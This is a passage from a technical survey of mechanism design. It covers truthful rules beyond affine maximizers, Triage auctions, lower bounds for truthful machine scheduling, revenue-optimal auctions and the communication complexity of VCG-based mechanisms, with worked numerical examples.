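Now suppose agent 1 values b at 0.2 and c at 0.8, agent 2 values b at 0.95 and c at 0.05, and both value a at 0.1. The rule picks c because agent 1 prefers it to b by 0.6, although b's total is 1.15 and c's is 0.85. When agent 1 prefers c to b by less than 0.5 and a is out of contention, the rule picks whichever of b and c has the larger total. An affine maximizer would need equal weights and equal fixed numbers for b and c to match those choices, and it would then pick b here. The rule is therefore not an affine maximizer,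 even though it can return all three alternatives.

The limit on values blocks the step of the proof that adds leads together. In the example, c can win with a lead of (0.6, −0.9) over b, and b can win with a lead of (−0.7, −0.7) over a, since a starts 1.5 behind. By that step, c should beat a when its lead is the sum, (−0.1, −1.6). But c would then score 0.2 less than a, which would be a contradiction if such a profile existed. The domain contains no such profile, because agent 2 would have to value a at 1.6 more than c.

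### Smaller domains where the conclusion survives

The example depends on treating a differently from b and c. Mishra and Sen prove that every such example must treat some alternatives differently from others. Suppose each agent's values for all the alternatives can lie anywhere in one open interval, which may be bounded and may differ between agents. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule is neutral, payments can implement it only if it maximises a weighted sum of values. If the rule also ignores who sent which report, it must maximise the plain total, as on the unrestricted domain. This last result also holds when values run from exactly 0 up to some limit.

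Neutrality helps because the proof for neutral rules compares only columns of values that lie within the agents' intervals. Extending the proof to other rules adds a bonus to each alternative, which can push values outside the domain. In the example, the bonus for alternative a would be 0.75 per agent, which would lift every value above 0.25 past the limit of 1.

Mishra and Sen consider neutrality reasonable when a city planner chooses between an opera house, a school and a park. But if the projects cost different amounts and the planner wants to take that into account, the rule is not neutral and the theorem does not apply.

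Carbajal and colleagues allow any rule and extract two requirements on the domain from Roberts' argument. The first, "elevation of pairs", applies when two types disagree about how much better x is than y. The domain must then contain a third type whose value difference between x and y lies between theirs. This type must value x, relative to every other alternative, more than the first type does, and y more than the second type does. The second requirement, "flexibility", says (for finitely many alternatives) that an agent may have any value differences among any three alternatives while valuing the rest as little as the proof needs. If a domain meets both requirements, a rule that can return at least three alternatives is implementable if and only if it is a lexicographic affine maximizer. Bounded values violate flexibility, as the impossible difference of 1.6 shows.

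Even thin domains can meet these requirements. Suppose the alternatives are a bridge with two or four lanes and a stadium with 50,000, 60,000 or 70,000 seats. The planner knows that every agent is indifferent between at least two of the five, as a commuter who doesn't care about the size of the stadium would be, but not which two. The domain then consists of all lists of five non-negative values in which at least two are equal. It is not convex, since the average of (0, 0, 1, 2, 4) and (5, 1, 8, 0, 0) has no repeated value. But an agent can have any differences in value among any three alternatives while being indifferent between the other two, so Roberts' conclusion holds.

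Knowing how an agent ranks particular alternatives is another matter, even when values have no upper limit. In another example from Carbajal and colleagues, the planner knows that agent 1 likes x at least as much as y and z, and likes w no more than either. For agent 2, w is at the bottom, then x, with y and z at the top. The rule picks whichever of x, y and z has the greatest total, with an exception for certain profiles like this one:

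| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the rule picks w, the worst alternative for the group. Agent 1 would pay 0.5 for x and nothing for the others, and agent 2 would pay 0.5 for y or z and nothing for w or x, so both are indifferent among all four and have no reason to lie. An affine maximizer would choose w here only if it gave w a fixed number at least 0.5 above the others. But then it would also choose w when everyone values all four alternatives equally, which the rule does not do. This example relies on exact ties, so it matters less in practice than the example with bounded values, where the rule departs from the affine family over a wide range of profiles.

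The same theorem covers infinite sets of alternatives, provided agents might have any continuous valuation over a suitable space, or any smooth one. It would apply to a regulator dividing pollution rights among firms if the firms' and residents' values could depend in any continuous way on who pollutes how much. It does not apply to Laffont and Maskin's rule for a public good, which cubes one agent's marginal value, because their agents' values come from a much narrower class.

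### Changing the values and keeping the choices

If agent 1 has finitely many possible types, we can turn the hospital's cubic rule into the greatest-total rule by replacing each d_1 with its cube and leaving the choices as they were. The rule then picks x when the new differences add up to at least zero. Cubing preserves the order of agent 1's types, so payments can implement exactly the same rules as before for agent 1 on its own.

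Lin and Tran (2017), in *Two-Player Incentive Compatible Outcome Functions Are Affine Maximizers*, study two agents with finitely many types and any finite number of alternatives. They prove that, for any implementable rule, one can change the valuations in the agents' types so that the same pattern of choices becomes an affine maximizer, without changing which rules payments can implement for agent 1 alone.

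In one of their examples, each agent has three possible types, written here as values for a, b and c. The table shows the rule's choices.

| | Agent 2: (0, 5, −5) | Agent 2: (0, −2, 9) | Agent 2: (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: (0, 2, 3) | b | a | a |
| Agent 1: (0, 4, 2) | b | a | b |
| Agent 1: (0, 3, 7) | c | c | c |

Payments can implement this rule, but it is not an affine maximizer with positive weights. If it were an affine maximizer, b would have to score at least as high as a in the top left cell, a at least as high as c in the top middle, a at least as high as b in the centre, and c at least as high as b in the bottom left. If we add these four inequalities, counting the first one three times and the third one twice, the fixed numbers and agent 2's weight cancel. This leaves −w_1 ≥ 0, so w_1 cannot be positive.

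If agent 2's value for c changes from −5 to 4.3 in its first type and from 9 to 0.5 in its second, the same nine choices maximise the total value after subtracting 4 for b and 6.5 for c.

This theorem shows that, with two agents and finitely many types, an affine maximizer can produce any pattern of choices if the types are given suitable values. A rule therefore fails to be an affine maximizer only because of the particular values in its types. The theorem does not let a planner replace one rule with another, because the planner cannot change the agents' actual values.

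Lin and Tran give counterexamples showing that the result fails with three agents. With two agents, it fails if the change of values must preserve the implementable rules for both agents, or if a single change must convert two rules. They left open whether the theorem holds for continuous domains. If it held on the unrestricted domain, it would give a new proof of Roberts' theorem for two agents, because the implementable rules there determine the types completely.

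### Auctions

Auctions fall outside all the extensions that allow a continuum of types. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that PAD does not restrict auction rules, because each bidder is indifferent to what the others receive. Assuming neutrality does not help either. Mishra and Sen point out that if two objects are for sale to two buyers, buyer 1's value for the allocation that gives buyer 2 everything is always zero, so it does not vary over an interval.

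There was still reason to expect affine maximizers, because earlier work had shown that truthful mechanisms must take this form when there are two bidders and every item is always sold. In that case, each bidder's own bundle determines the whole allocation, so the indifference disappears. Dobzinski and Nisan write that they were surprised to find other truthful auctions that come arbitrarily close to the greatest total value, though these sometimes leave items unsold.

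Their setting is an auction of m identical items. A bidder's type lists its value for each quantity. This value is zero for no items and never falls as the quantity rises. They call their mechanisms Triage auctions because the prices depend on which of three ranges a rival's type falls in.

An auction offers two items to two bidders, Alice and Bob. Alice values one item at v(1) and two at v(2). The auction's parameters are a weight w and two numbers θ_A and θ_B, each between 0 and 1, that add up to at least 1. With w = 1, Bob's prices are as follows.

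| Alice's v(1) as a share of v(2) | Bob's price for one item | Bob's price for two items |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 − θ_B | θ_B v(2) | v(2) |
| From 1 − θ_B to θ_A | v(2) − v(1) | v(2) |
| Above θ_A | v(1)/θ_A − v(1) | v(1)/θ_A |

The middle row contains the VCG prices. When Alice has little use for a single item, Bob gets a discount on one item. When one item is worth nearly as much to her as two, Bob pays the same extra amount whether he buys one item or two. For other values of w, all of Bob's prices are multiplied by w. Alice's prices follow the same table, with A and B swapped and 1/w in place of w.

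Suppose θ_A and θ_B are both 0.8. Alice values one item at 1 and two at 10, and Bob values one at 8.5 and two at 9. The VCG mechanism would sell both items to Alice for 9. In the Triage auction, Bob can buy one item for 8 or two for 10, so he buys one. Alice can buy one for 2.125 or two for 10.625, so she buys nothing and one item goes unsold. The total value is 8.5, but the maximum possible is 10.

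The discount in one bidder's prices matches the surcharge in the other's, so the auction never sells more items than it has. Bob buys one item if it is worth at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him. Alice buys both if Bob's value for one item, divided by 0.8, is at most 10, which means his value is at most 8. Apart from ties, exactly one of these conditions holds.

Bob's single item thus beats Alice's pair once he values it at 80% of what she values the pair. But when both bidders care only about having two items, the higher value wins. The rule is not an affine maximizer, because no fixed weights on the bidders' values produce both results. Adding a constant to each outcome cannot fix this, since doubling everyone's values would leave the auction's choice unchanged.

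The approximation ratio is the worst-case factor by which the result falls short of the greatest total value. When w = 1, it is max(1/θ_A, 1/θ_B), which equals 1.25 in the example and approaches 1 as θ_A and θ_B approach 1. If all three parameters equal 1, the auction is the VCG mechanism. Similar auctions exist for any number of items.

### Why there are no others for two items

Dobzinski and Nisan call an auction scalable if its choice does not depend on the currency in which bidders state their values. For two identical items and two bidders, they prove that Triage auctions are the only scalable truthful auctions with an approximation ratio better than 2. In the proof, they analyze the prices instead of the choices and use the approximation guarantee from the start.

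Two of its steps show where the parameters come from. Suppose first that neither bidder values a single item on its own. Bob's price for the pair is then some multiple w of Alice's value for it, and Alice's price is some multiple w′ of Bob's value. If w times w′ were less than 1, then for some values both bidders would buy the pair, and the auction would sell the same two items twice. If the product were greater than 1, then for some values neither would buy, and the total value would be zero, an unlimited shortfall. So w′ = 1/w.

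Next, suppose Bob again wants only the pair, at value u. Alice's price for two items is u/w, and we can write her price for one item as θ_A u/w. Suppose also that v(1) > θ_A v(2). As u rises, Alice first switches from buying the pair to buying one item, so Bob still cannot have both. She stops buying altogether once θ_A u/w exceeds v(1). Bob must then get both items, since otherwise the total would again be zero. So Bob's price for the pair must be w v(1)/θ_A, the formula in the last row of the table.

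The longest part of the proof shows that prices in the middle range must be those of a weighted VCG mechanism. The threshold of 2 matters because Dobzinski and Nisan also found two families of auctions outside the affine class, and those do no better than about 2.

### More items, and a limit on computation

With more than two items, reducing the auction to the two-item case gives a nearly complete description. If bidders value any amount from ℓ to m − 1 items equally, and may value all m items more, the auction works like one with two items, where ℓ corresponds to one item and m to two. This smaller auction inherits truthfulness, scalability and the approximation ratio, so it must be a Triage auction. But the same quantity can correspond to one item in one reduction and to two in another, and the two price formulas have to agree. Therefore θ_A and θ_B must equal 1 in many of the reductions,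 which makes those Triage auctions weighted VCG mechanisms.

Any scalable truthful auction for two bidders with an approximation ratio better than 2 must therefore maximise a weighted sum of values whenever a single item is worth nothing to either bidder and neither gains from receiving m − 1 items instead of m − 2. The auction may use a different rule for other types, but the types covered by this result include the computationally hard cases.

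When the number of units m is very large, a practical auction cannot ask bidders for a value for every quantity, so its running time should grow with the number of digits in m instead of with m itself. Under that limit, finding the exact best division takes exponentially many questions to the bidders, but coming within any fixed percentage of the best is feasible if bidders are honest. If computation is unlimited, the VCG mechanism finds the exact best division even with self-interested bidders. Dobzinski and Nisan show that requiring both speed and truthfulness is much more restrictive than requiring either alone. For two or more bidders, a scalable, deterministic truthful auction that guarantees more than half of the best total value would have to solve the hard cases exactly, so no fast one exists. They had earlier designed a fast truthful auction that guarantees half, so the bound is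 tight for this class.

The proof does not cover randomised auctions or auctions that are not scalable. Dobzinski and Dughmi had already avoided the bound with a fast, scalable randomised auction that comes as close to the optimum as desired. Dobzinski and Nisan believe the theorem holds without scalability but could not prove this, even for two items and two bidders. Proving that case would be enough, because the reduction from m items to two does not use scalability.

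### Domains without a description

For single-object auctions, Marchant and Mishra cite a characterisation by Mishra and Quadir (2014) that covers a larger class than the affine maximizers. Characterisations are rare when a bidder's type consists of several numbers and the planner knows something about their structure. The 2015 version of Dobzinski and Nisan's paper characterises only approximately efficient, scalable auctions of identical items with two bidders. It does not cover auctions of different items, where a bidder may have a value for every bundle, or scheduling problems in which each machine's time for every task is private information.

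For public decisions too, Mishra and Sen left open what implementable rules look like when values are bounded and the rule is not neutral. An example is a planner who knows that no resident would pay more than some maximum for any project and who cares about the projects' costs. Marchant and Mishra asked whether their generalised utilities could fill such gaps. With suitable restrictions, a rule that maximises a sum of these utilities is still implementable when there are more than two alternatives, but they did not know whether every implementable rule takes this form.

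## Goals other than total value: finishing time and revenue

On the unrestricted domain, Roberts' theorem leaves only affine maximizers, even for a planner who does not aim to maximize a weighted sum of values. Restricted domains allow other rules, but these help such a planner only if some of them come closer to the planner's goal than affine maximizers do. Computer scientists have studied whether such rules exist most closely for a problem that Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen posed in 1999, in which several machines must carry out a list of tasks and the planner wants the last machine to finish as early as possible.

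### Scheduling tasks on machines

There are n machines and m tasks. Machine i needs t_ij units of time for task j, and only its owner knows these times. The times can be arbitrary, so machine 1 may be faster at one task and machine 2 at another. The planner assigns each task to one machine and pays the owners. An alternative is an assignment of all the tasks. An owner's value for it is minus the time its machine would need, and the owner's utility is this value plus the payment.

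The makespan is the time at which the last machine finishes. Minimising it means maximising the lowest value to any owner, which payments could not achieve in the earlier examples and cannot achieve exactly here. Researchers therefore look for truthful mechanisms with a low approximation ratio, which here is the ratio of the mechanism's makespan to the shortest possible one.

Roberts' theorem does not apply, because each owner cares only about which tasks their own machine gets. But the domain is convex, so a deterministic rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies weak monotonicity.

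The VCG mechanism gives each task to the machine that is fastest at it and pays that machine's owner the second-shortest time for the task. This minimises the total working time, so the total is no more than under the schedule with the shortest makespan, where it is at most n times that makespan. No machine works longer than the total, so VCG's makespan is at most n times the shortest possible.

VCG can also be that bad. Suppose there are three machines and three tasks, and each task takes 1 unit of time on machine 1 and 1.1 units on the others. VCG gives all three tasks to machine 1, which finishes at time 3. Giving each machine one task would finish at time 1.1. VCG's assignment saves 0.2 units of total work but nearly triples the makespan. With n machines and n tasks, the ratio approaches n as the difference in speed shrinks.

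The loss arises because each owner has several private times. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed in 2001 that if the task lengths are public and each owner's only private information is its machine's speed, a truthful mechanism can find the best schedule, given enough computing time.

### A lower bound of 2

Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2, even with two machines. Let a_j be 1 if machine 1 gets task j and 0 if it does not, and let primes mark the values after its owner changes its report. In terms of times, weak monotonicity requires

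Σ_j (a_j′ − a_j)(t_1j′ − t_1j) ≤ 0.

Suppose the owner reports a shorter time for every task that machine 1 has and a longer time for every other task. For a task machine 1 has, the second bracket is negative and the first is 0 or −1. For any other task, the second bracket is positive and the first is 0 or 1. No term is negative, so every term must be zero, and machine 1 keeps exactly the same tasks.

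Suppose every task takes 1 unit on both machines. One machine, say machine 2, gets at least half of the tasks. Now suppose machine 1's times change to almost nothing for the tasks it has and slightly more than 1 for the others. Machine 1 still gets the same tasks, so machine 2 must still do all of its own. But machine 1 could do its own tasks almost instantly and take half of machine 2's. With 100 tasks split evenly, machine 2 works for 50 units when both machines could finish in about 25. As the number of tasks grows, the ratio of the mechanism's finishing time to the shortest possible one can be made as close to 2 as desired, however the mechanism split the tasks.

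This argument is weaker with three machines, because fixing machine 1's tasks does not stop the mechanism from moving tasks between machines 2 and 3.

### From 2 to n

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better ratio than VCG's. The lower bound rose to 2.61 in 2007 and 3 in 2020. In 2009, Itai Ashlagi, Shahar Dobzinski and Ron Lavi proved a lower bound of n, the number of machines, but only for mechanisms that treat all machines alike. The first general bound that grows with n, 1 + √(n − 1), came in 2021. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) then proved in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* that n is the best possible ratio. The result holds even with unlimited computing time, so the loss is due to truthfulness alone.

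Using tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time avoids the difficulty with the third machine, because if one of the two does not get such a task, the other must. The important case is a star, in which one machine, the root, shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines, the leaves. Each leaf needs z units of time for its task.

With all other times fixed, the root gets the task it shares with a given leaf if its time is below some threshold, and the leaf gets it if the root's time is above. Suppose the star has two properties:

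- The root's thresholds add up to at least (n − 1)z.
- When the root's times are all just below their thresholds, it gets every task.

The root then works for about (n − 1)z, although the leaves could finish the shared tasks in z. Adding a task of length z that only the root can do raises the root's working time to about nz, while the best schedule still takes z.

To find a star with the first property, let ψ_ij(x) be the time below which machine i gets a task when machine j needs time x for it. Since i gets the task exactly when j does not, ψ_ij and ψ_ji are inverse functions. For example, if i gets the task whenever its time is less than twice j's, the functions are 2x and x/2. The areas under such a function and its inverse between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1. In the example, they are 1 and 1/4.

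Over all pairs of machines, the areas therefore add up to at least n(n − 1)/2. If each machine's thresholds as root added up to less than (n − 1)x for every x, the total would be smaller. So some machine and some time z give a star with the first property. This step requires that a threshold not depend on the times of other tasks between the same two machines. Christodoulou and colleagues ensure this by giving every task a time of zero on one of its two machines, which also keeps the unused tasks from affecting the best makespan.

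The second property is harder to prove. A mechanism might let the root keep either of two tasks at any time below 1, but not both when it needs 0.9 for each. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that if there are enough parallel tasks between the root and each leaf, one can choose one task for each leaf so that this does not happen. They call this the Box Theorem because the set of times at which the root keeps everything is then a box.

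The proof is by induction on the size of the star and uses a known result about two machines and two tasks. By that result, when all other times are fixed, a mechanism essentially either decides the two tasks separately or minimises a weighted sum of times plus a constant that depends on the assignment. The second kind is an affine maximizer stated in terms of costs. If the mechanism decides the tasks separately, replacing one of the root's tasks with a parallel one gives a box. If it minimises a weighted sum, the boundaries are straight lines, and moving them leads to a contradiction with the result for smaller stars.

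In the worst case, no deterministic rule outside the affine family does better than VCG, but on narrower domains some do. If every time is either "low" or "high", two publicly known values that are the same for all tasks, the mechanism that Lavi and Swamy designed from the cycle inequalities has a ratio of 2 for any number of machines, and no truthful mechanism can do better than 1.1. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou showed that VCG's own ratio also grows much more slowly than n, no faster than log n / log log n, if the times are random and satisfy independence and symmetry assumptions.

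### Two kinds of truthful lottery

A randomised mechanism is universally truthful if it draws a deterministic truthful mechanism at random, without using the reports, and then runs it. Honesty is a dominant strategy even for an owner who knows the result of the draw. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises each owner's average utility over the draw, whatever the others report, though an owner who knew the result might prefer to lie. Every universally truthful mechanism is truthful in expectation, but the converse does not hold. For both kinds, the ratio compares the expected makespan with the makespan of the best schedule.

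With two machines, Nisan and Ronen's universally truthful mechanism has a ratio of 7/4, which is better than any deterministic one. For n machines, Pinyan Lu and Changyuan Yu published two mechanisms in 2008, a universally truthful one with a ratio of about 0.837n and one that is truthful in expectation with a ratio of (n + 5)/2. The best known lower bound was 2 − 1/n, so until 2026 no one had ruled out a truthful randomized mechanism with a constant ratio.

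Lu and Yu's second mechanism builds on a rule that gives task j to machine i with probability proportional to 1/t_ij², where t_ij is the time machine i needs for task j. If two machines need 1 and 2 units of time for a task, their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. Payments can implement this rule because the rule assigns each task separately and a machine's chance of getting a task falls as its time for that task rises.

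The rule also limits each machine's expected working time, or load. Let T be the best makespan. The tasks that the best schedule gives to machine i add at most T to its load. Now take a task that the best schedule gives to some other machine s, and suppose i needs a units for it and s needs b. Machine i gets it with probability at most b²/(a² + b²), so the task adds at most ab²/(a² + b²) to i's expected load. That is at most b/2, because 2ab ≤ a² + b². The tasks of s therefore add at most T/2, and the expected load of i is at most

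T + (n − 1)T/2 = (n + 1)T/2.

But the makespan is the largest of n random loads, and its average is larger than any one machine's average load. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, September 2026) presents a universally truthful mechanism for which this difference is small when n is large. For each task, the mechanism keeps only the machines that need at most twice the shortest time. It multiplies each one's squared time by an independent exponential random number and gives the task to the machine with the smallest product. Among these machines, the probabilities are the same as before, and for any given random numbers a machine never loses a task by being faster.

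Because the draws for different tasks are independent and no single task is very long, the loads stay close to their averages. The mechanism's ratio is at most (n + 1)/2 + 2√(n ln n) + 2, which is n/2 plus lower-order terms. This bound is about 95 for 100 machines and 669 for 1,000, and it improves on 0.837n only above about 200 machines.

### Lower bounds for lotteries

The September paper also contains the first lower bound for universally truthful mechanisms that grows linearly with the number of machines, n. The bound is (3/2 − √2)(n − 1), or about 0.086(n − 1), and it applies to lotteries over a finite or countable list of mechanisms. Anastasiadis and colleagues construct random problems on which every deterministic truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio does badly on average. Any lottery over such mechanisms therefore does badly on at least one of the problems.

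Their problems are stars in which each leaf needs about 1 unit of time for its task and the root needs a shorter time c for each task. If the root and a leaf both needed 1 unit for their shared task, one of them would have to get it, so on average the root would get at least half of its tasks at that time. The tasks it would get are the root's strong tasks, and B is their number. By the Box Theorem, the root keeps all its tasks if it needs about 1 unit for each strong task and no time for the rest. The root's payment must therefore fall by at least about 1 for each strong task it gives up.

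When the root needs only c for each task, giving up a task saves c. If the root keeps K tasks, then

c(n − 1 − K) ≥ B − K.

With B = (n − 1)/2, the root's load cK is at least (n − 1)c(1/2 − c)/(1 − c). This lower bound is largest when c is about 0.29, where it equals about 0.086(n − 1). Since the best schedule takes at most 1, the mechanism's finishing time is at least about 0.086(n − 1) times the optimum.

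In November, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) raised the lower bound to (n + 1)/2 and extended it to every mechanism that is truthful in expectation. Both groups used AI models to help with their proofs.

Both begin by replacing the lottery with its averages. If the lottery gives machine i a task with probability 0.3, the new mechanism gives i three tenths of the task. The new mechanism is truthful because owners' expected utilities depend only on these averages. Its makespan is at most the lottery's expected makespan, since the largest average load cannot exceed the average of the largest load. So a lower bound for mechanisms that split tasks also applies to lotteries.

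Suppose the new mechanism splits each task by looking only at the times for that task. Let the root and the leaves of a star all need 1 unit for their shared tasks, and add a task of length 1 that only the root can do. The two shares of each shared task add up to 1, so the shares over all pairs of machines add up to n(n − 1)/2. Some machine therefore gets at least (n − 1)/2 when it is the root, and its load is at least (n + 1)/2, although the best schedule takes 1. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács had published this argument by 2010. A mechanism that considers all the tasks together could instead give the shared tasks to the leaves, but the new proofs show that a truthful mechanism can make little use of the times for other tasks.

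#### Many parallel tasks

Anastasiadis and colleagues add many parallel tasks between each pair of machines. They also add a large reservoir of "free" tasks, which take no time on one of their two machines. They then average the mechanism over all relabellings of parallel tasks and over different numbers of reservoir tasks. In the averaged mechanism, changing a free task from one kind to another has almost no effect on the other tasks, because this is the same as adding a reservoir task of one kind and removing one of another.

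The next step is to show that two parallel tasks do not affect each other. An owner's share of a task is the rate at which its utility falls as its time for that task rises. Let A be the part of owner i's loss of utility that is not the sum of its losses from the two tasks alone, and let B be the same for owner j. Because the owners' shares of each task add up to 1, the rate at which A changes with i's time for a task is minus the rate at which B changes with j's time for it. Applying a Laplace transform, an integral that turns rates of change into multiples, gives one linear equation for each task. The only solution to these two equations in two unknowns is zero, so A and B are both zero.

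Suppose the root shares ℓ parallel tasks with each leaf. These tasks do not affect each other, so each has only 1/ℓ of the group's effect on the root's tasks with other leaves. The root therefore keeps at least a fraction (1 − 1/ℓ)^(n − 2) of the (n − 1)/2 it would get if the mechanism decided each task separately. With n = 10 machines and ℓ = 1,000, this fraction is 0.992, and it approaches 1 as ℓ grows.

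#### A polynomial that cannot fall quickly

Wang and colleagues measure how much the split of one task depends on which other tasks are present. For two tasks, this interaction is the change in a machine's share of the first when the second is added. For larger groups, they subtract the interactions within smaller groups. Here too, a Laplace transform leads to linear equations, with one equation for each task in a group and one unknown for each of the n machines. If a group has at least n tasks, there are enough equations to force the unknowns to be zero. They use this to construct, from any truthful mechanism that splits tasks, another with almost the same ratio and no interactions among n or more tasks.

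They then choose a random machine as the root of a star. Each leaf shares L small tasks with the root, and the root also has L small tasks of its own. Each task takes 1/L units and is present with probability ρ. Because there are no interactions among n or more tasks, the root's expected load is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most n − 1, however large L is.

If ρ is so small that there is rarely more than one task, a shared task does not reveal which of its two machines is the root. The root therefore gets half of it on average, and its expected load is about ρ(n + 1)/2. For larger ρ, the best schedule divides the many small tasks evenly among the n machines and finishes in about ρ. The root's expected load divided by ρ always lies between 0 and n, and a polynomial of limited degree that stays within fixed bounds cannot fall very quickly near zero. With a small ρ and a much larger L, the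 root's load is therefore still about ρ(n + 1)/2, which is about (n + 1)/2 times the best finishing time.

### Matching mechanisms

Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, gave a third proof of the lower bound the same month, and a mechanism that matches it for seven or more machines. The mechanism gives each machine each task with the same probability as Lu and Yu's, but coordinates the draws for different tasks so that the loads vary less. For fewer machines, Li's bounds on the best possible ratio are:

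| Machines | No ratio can be lower than | Best known ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.506 | 1.506 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.28 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.63 |

For large n, randomisation can therefore halve VCG's worst-case loss but cannot reduce it further. For universally truthful mechanisms, a gap proportional to √(n log n) remains between the lower bound and the best known ratio.

### Revenue

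A seller who wants to maximise revenue cares about the payments as well as which alternative is chosen. The problem makes sense only if bidders can refuse to take part, so we assume that an honest bidder never pays more than the value of what it wins. The seller also needs some idea of how likely different values are, because no single auction raises the most revenue at every profile.

Roger Myerson solved the problem for a single item in 1981. Suppose a bidder's value is at most v with probability F(v), and f is the corresponding density. The bidder's virtual value is

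v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The expected revenue of a truthful auction is the expected virtual value of the winner, if bidders' values are independent and a bidder with the lowest possible value gets no utility. If virtual values rise with true values, the seller therefore maximizes expected revenue by selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping the item if all virtual values are negative. When every bidder's value v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1 and the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, which is an affine maximizer.

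Myerson's auction is not, in general, an affine maximizer. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0, 1] and bidder 2's value is at most v with probability v², so bidder 2's virtual value is 1.5v − 0.5/v. To beat bids of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 from bidder 2, bidder 1 must bid more than about 0.533, 0.729 and 0.897. This threshold rises by 0.196 and then by 0.168, although bidder 2's bid rises by 0.15 each time. Under an affine maximizer, the two increases would be equal.

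A seller with several items has no formula like Myerson's. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026) attributes this to the constraints that truthfulness imposes, which are much more complex than with one item and make the problem hard even with one bidder. Affine maximizers are truthful whatever their weights and fixed numbers, and with suitable payments no honest bidder loses by taking part. A seller can therefore search for the best weights and fixed numbers without checking incentives at each step, as *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) explains.

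The search can be large. If each of m items can go to any of n bidders or stay with the seller, there are (n + 1)^m outcomes, which is more than a million for three bidders and ten items. Researchers therefore often limit the auction to a smaller number of outcomes, which may include lotteries, and use machine learning to choose these outcomes along with the weights and fixed numbers. The search cannot show whether an auction outside the family would raise more revenue.

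*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) proves that, in one case, an affine maximizer raises the most expected revenue of any truthful auction, including lotteries, in which honest bidders never lose money. Two bidders compete for two items, and each values the pair at the sum of its values for the two items. All four values are independent and uniformly distributed between c and c + 1. The auction chooses the outcome with the highest score. An outcome's score is its total value, minus 1/3 if each bidder gets one item. The score for "no sale" is a fixed number slightly above 2c, the lowest possible value of the pair. This auction is optimal if c is at least 91/15 (about 6.07).

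For example, let c be 7, and suppose bidder 1 values the items at 7.5 and 7.1 and bidder 2 values them at 7.3 and 7.2. Giving each item to the bidder who values it more yields a total value of 14.7, but the deduction lowers the score to about 14.37. Bidder 1 therefore gets both items, which it values at 14.6, and pays 14.5, bidder 2's value for the pair. VCG would have sold the items separately for 7.3 and 7.1, a total of 14.4. This auction raises 0.1 more revenue than VCG but yields 0.1 less total value.

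When c is 7, separate second-price auctions would bring in 14.667 on average, a second-price auction for the pair would bring in 14.767, and Okada and Mikami's auction brings in 14.786. The option of keeping the items accounts for only about 0.00003 of the gain. If the seller must sell both items, the same auction without that option is optimal for every c ≥ 0. If the seller may keep them and c is below 91/15, Okada and Mikami do not determine which auction is best.

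## How much communication truthful mechanisms need

A bidder in Okada and Mikami's auction reports only two numbers, but in general a bidder may have a separate value for every bundle. With m items there are 2^m bundles, which is more than a billion when m is 30, so no auctioneer can ask for all the values. Computer scientists therefore measure a procedure's communication, the number of bits that participants send in the worst case. They consider the procedure practical if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of m.

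What an auctioneer can achieve with a practical amount of communication depends on the bidders' valuations. The literature distinguishes five main classes of valuations, each containing the next. In all of them, extra items never lower the value of a bundle.

- General valuations satisfy no further condition.
- Subadditive valuations never make two bundles worth more together than the sum of their separate values.
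- XOS valuations come from several lists that give each item a value. A bundle is worth the highest total that any one list gives it. A cook who will make either soup or cake, whichever the ingredients suit better, might have such a valuation.
- Submodular valuations make an extra item worth less (or no more) as the bidder's bundle grows.
- Gross substitutes valuations, which came up earlier, describe a bidder who still wants the same items when only the prices of others rise.

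If bidders follow instructions honestly, a practical amount of communication is enough to find the exact best allocation for gross substitutes. For the larger classes, *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) lists the best approximation ratios possible under the same conditions: 2 for subadditive valuations, e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 for XOS, and about √m for general valuations. For submodular valuations, the best ratio lies between 1.23 and just under 1.58. The VCG mechanism would remove the incentive to lie, but it needs the exact best allocation, which takes exponential communication for every class except gross substitutes.

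### Why an almost best choice breaks the VCG mechanism

An obvious remedy is to find a good allocation instead of the best one and base VCG payments on it. In the running example, suppose the planner picks the alternative with the largest single reported value. With three agents and non-negative values, this rule always achieves at least a third of the maximum total value, since no alternative's total can exceed three times the largest single value.

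The largest number here is agent 1's 10 for a, so the rule picks a. Agent 2 values a at 0 and receives the others' total value for a, 10 + 1 = 11, minus the charge that does not depend on agent 2's report. If agent 2 instead reports 11 for b, the rule picks b, and agent 2 ends up with 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 minus the same charge. Agent 2 gains 7 by lying, which is exactly how much the lie raises the three agents' total value.

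Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that this holds generally. Since VCG payments align each agent's interests with the total value, an agent lies only to help the algorithm find a better outcome, but each agent must then guess how the others will lie. No bidder has a dominant strategy in one of their examples, an auction that sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins, so Alice would like to bid less than Bob. Bob would then like to bid less than Alice, and in some situations Carol wins.

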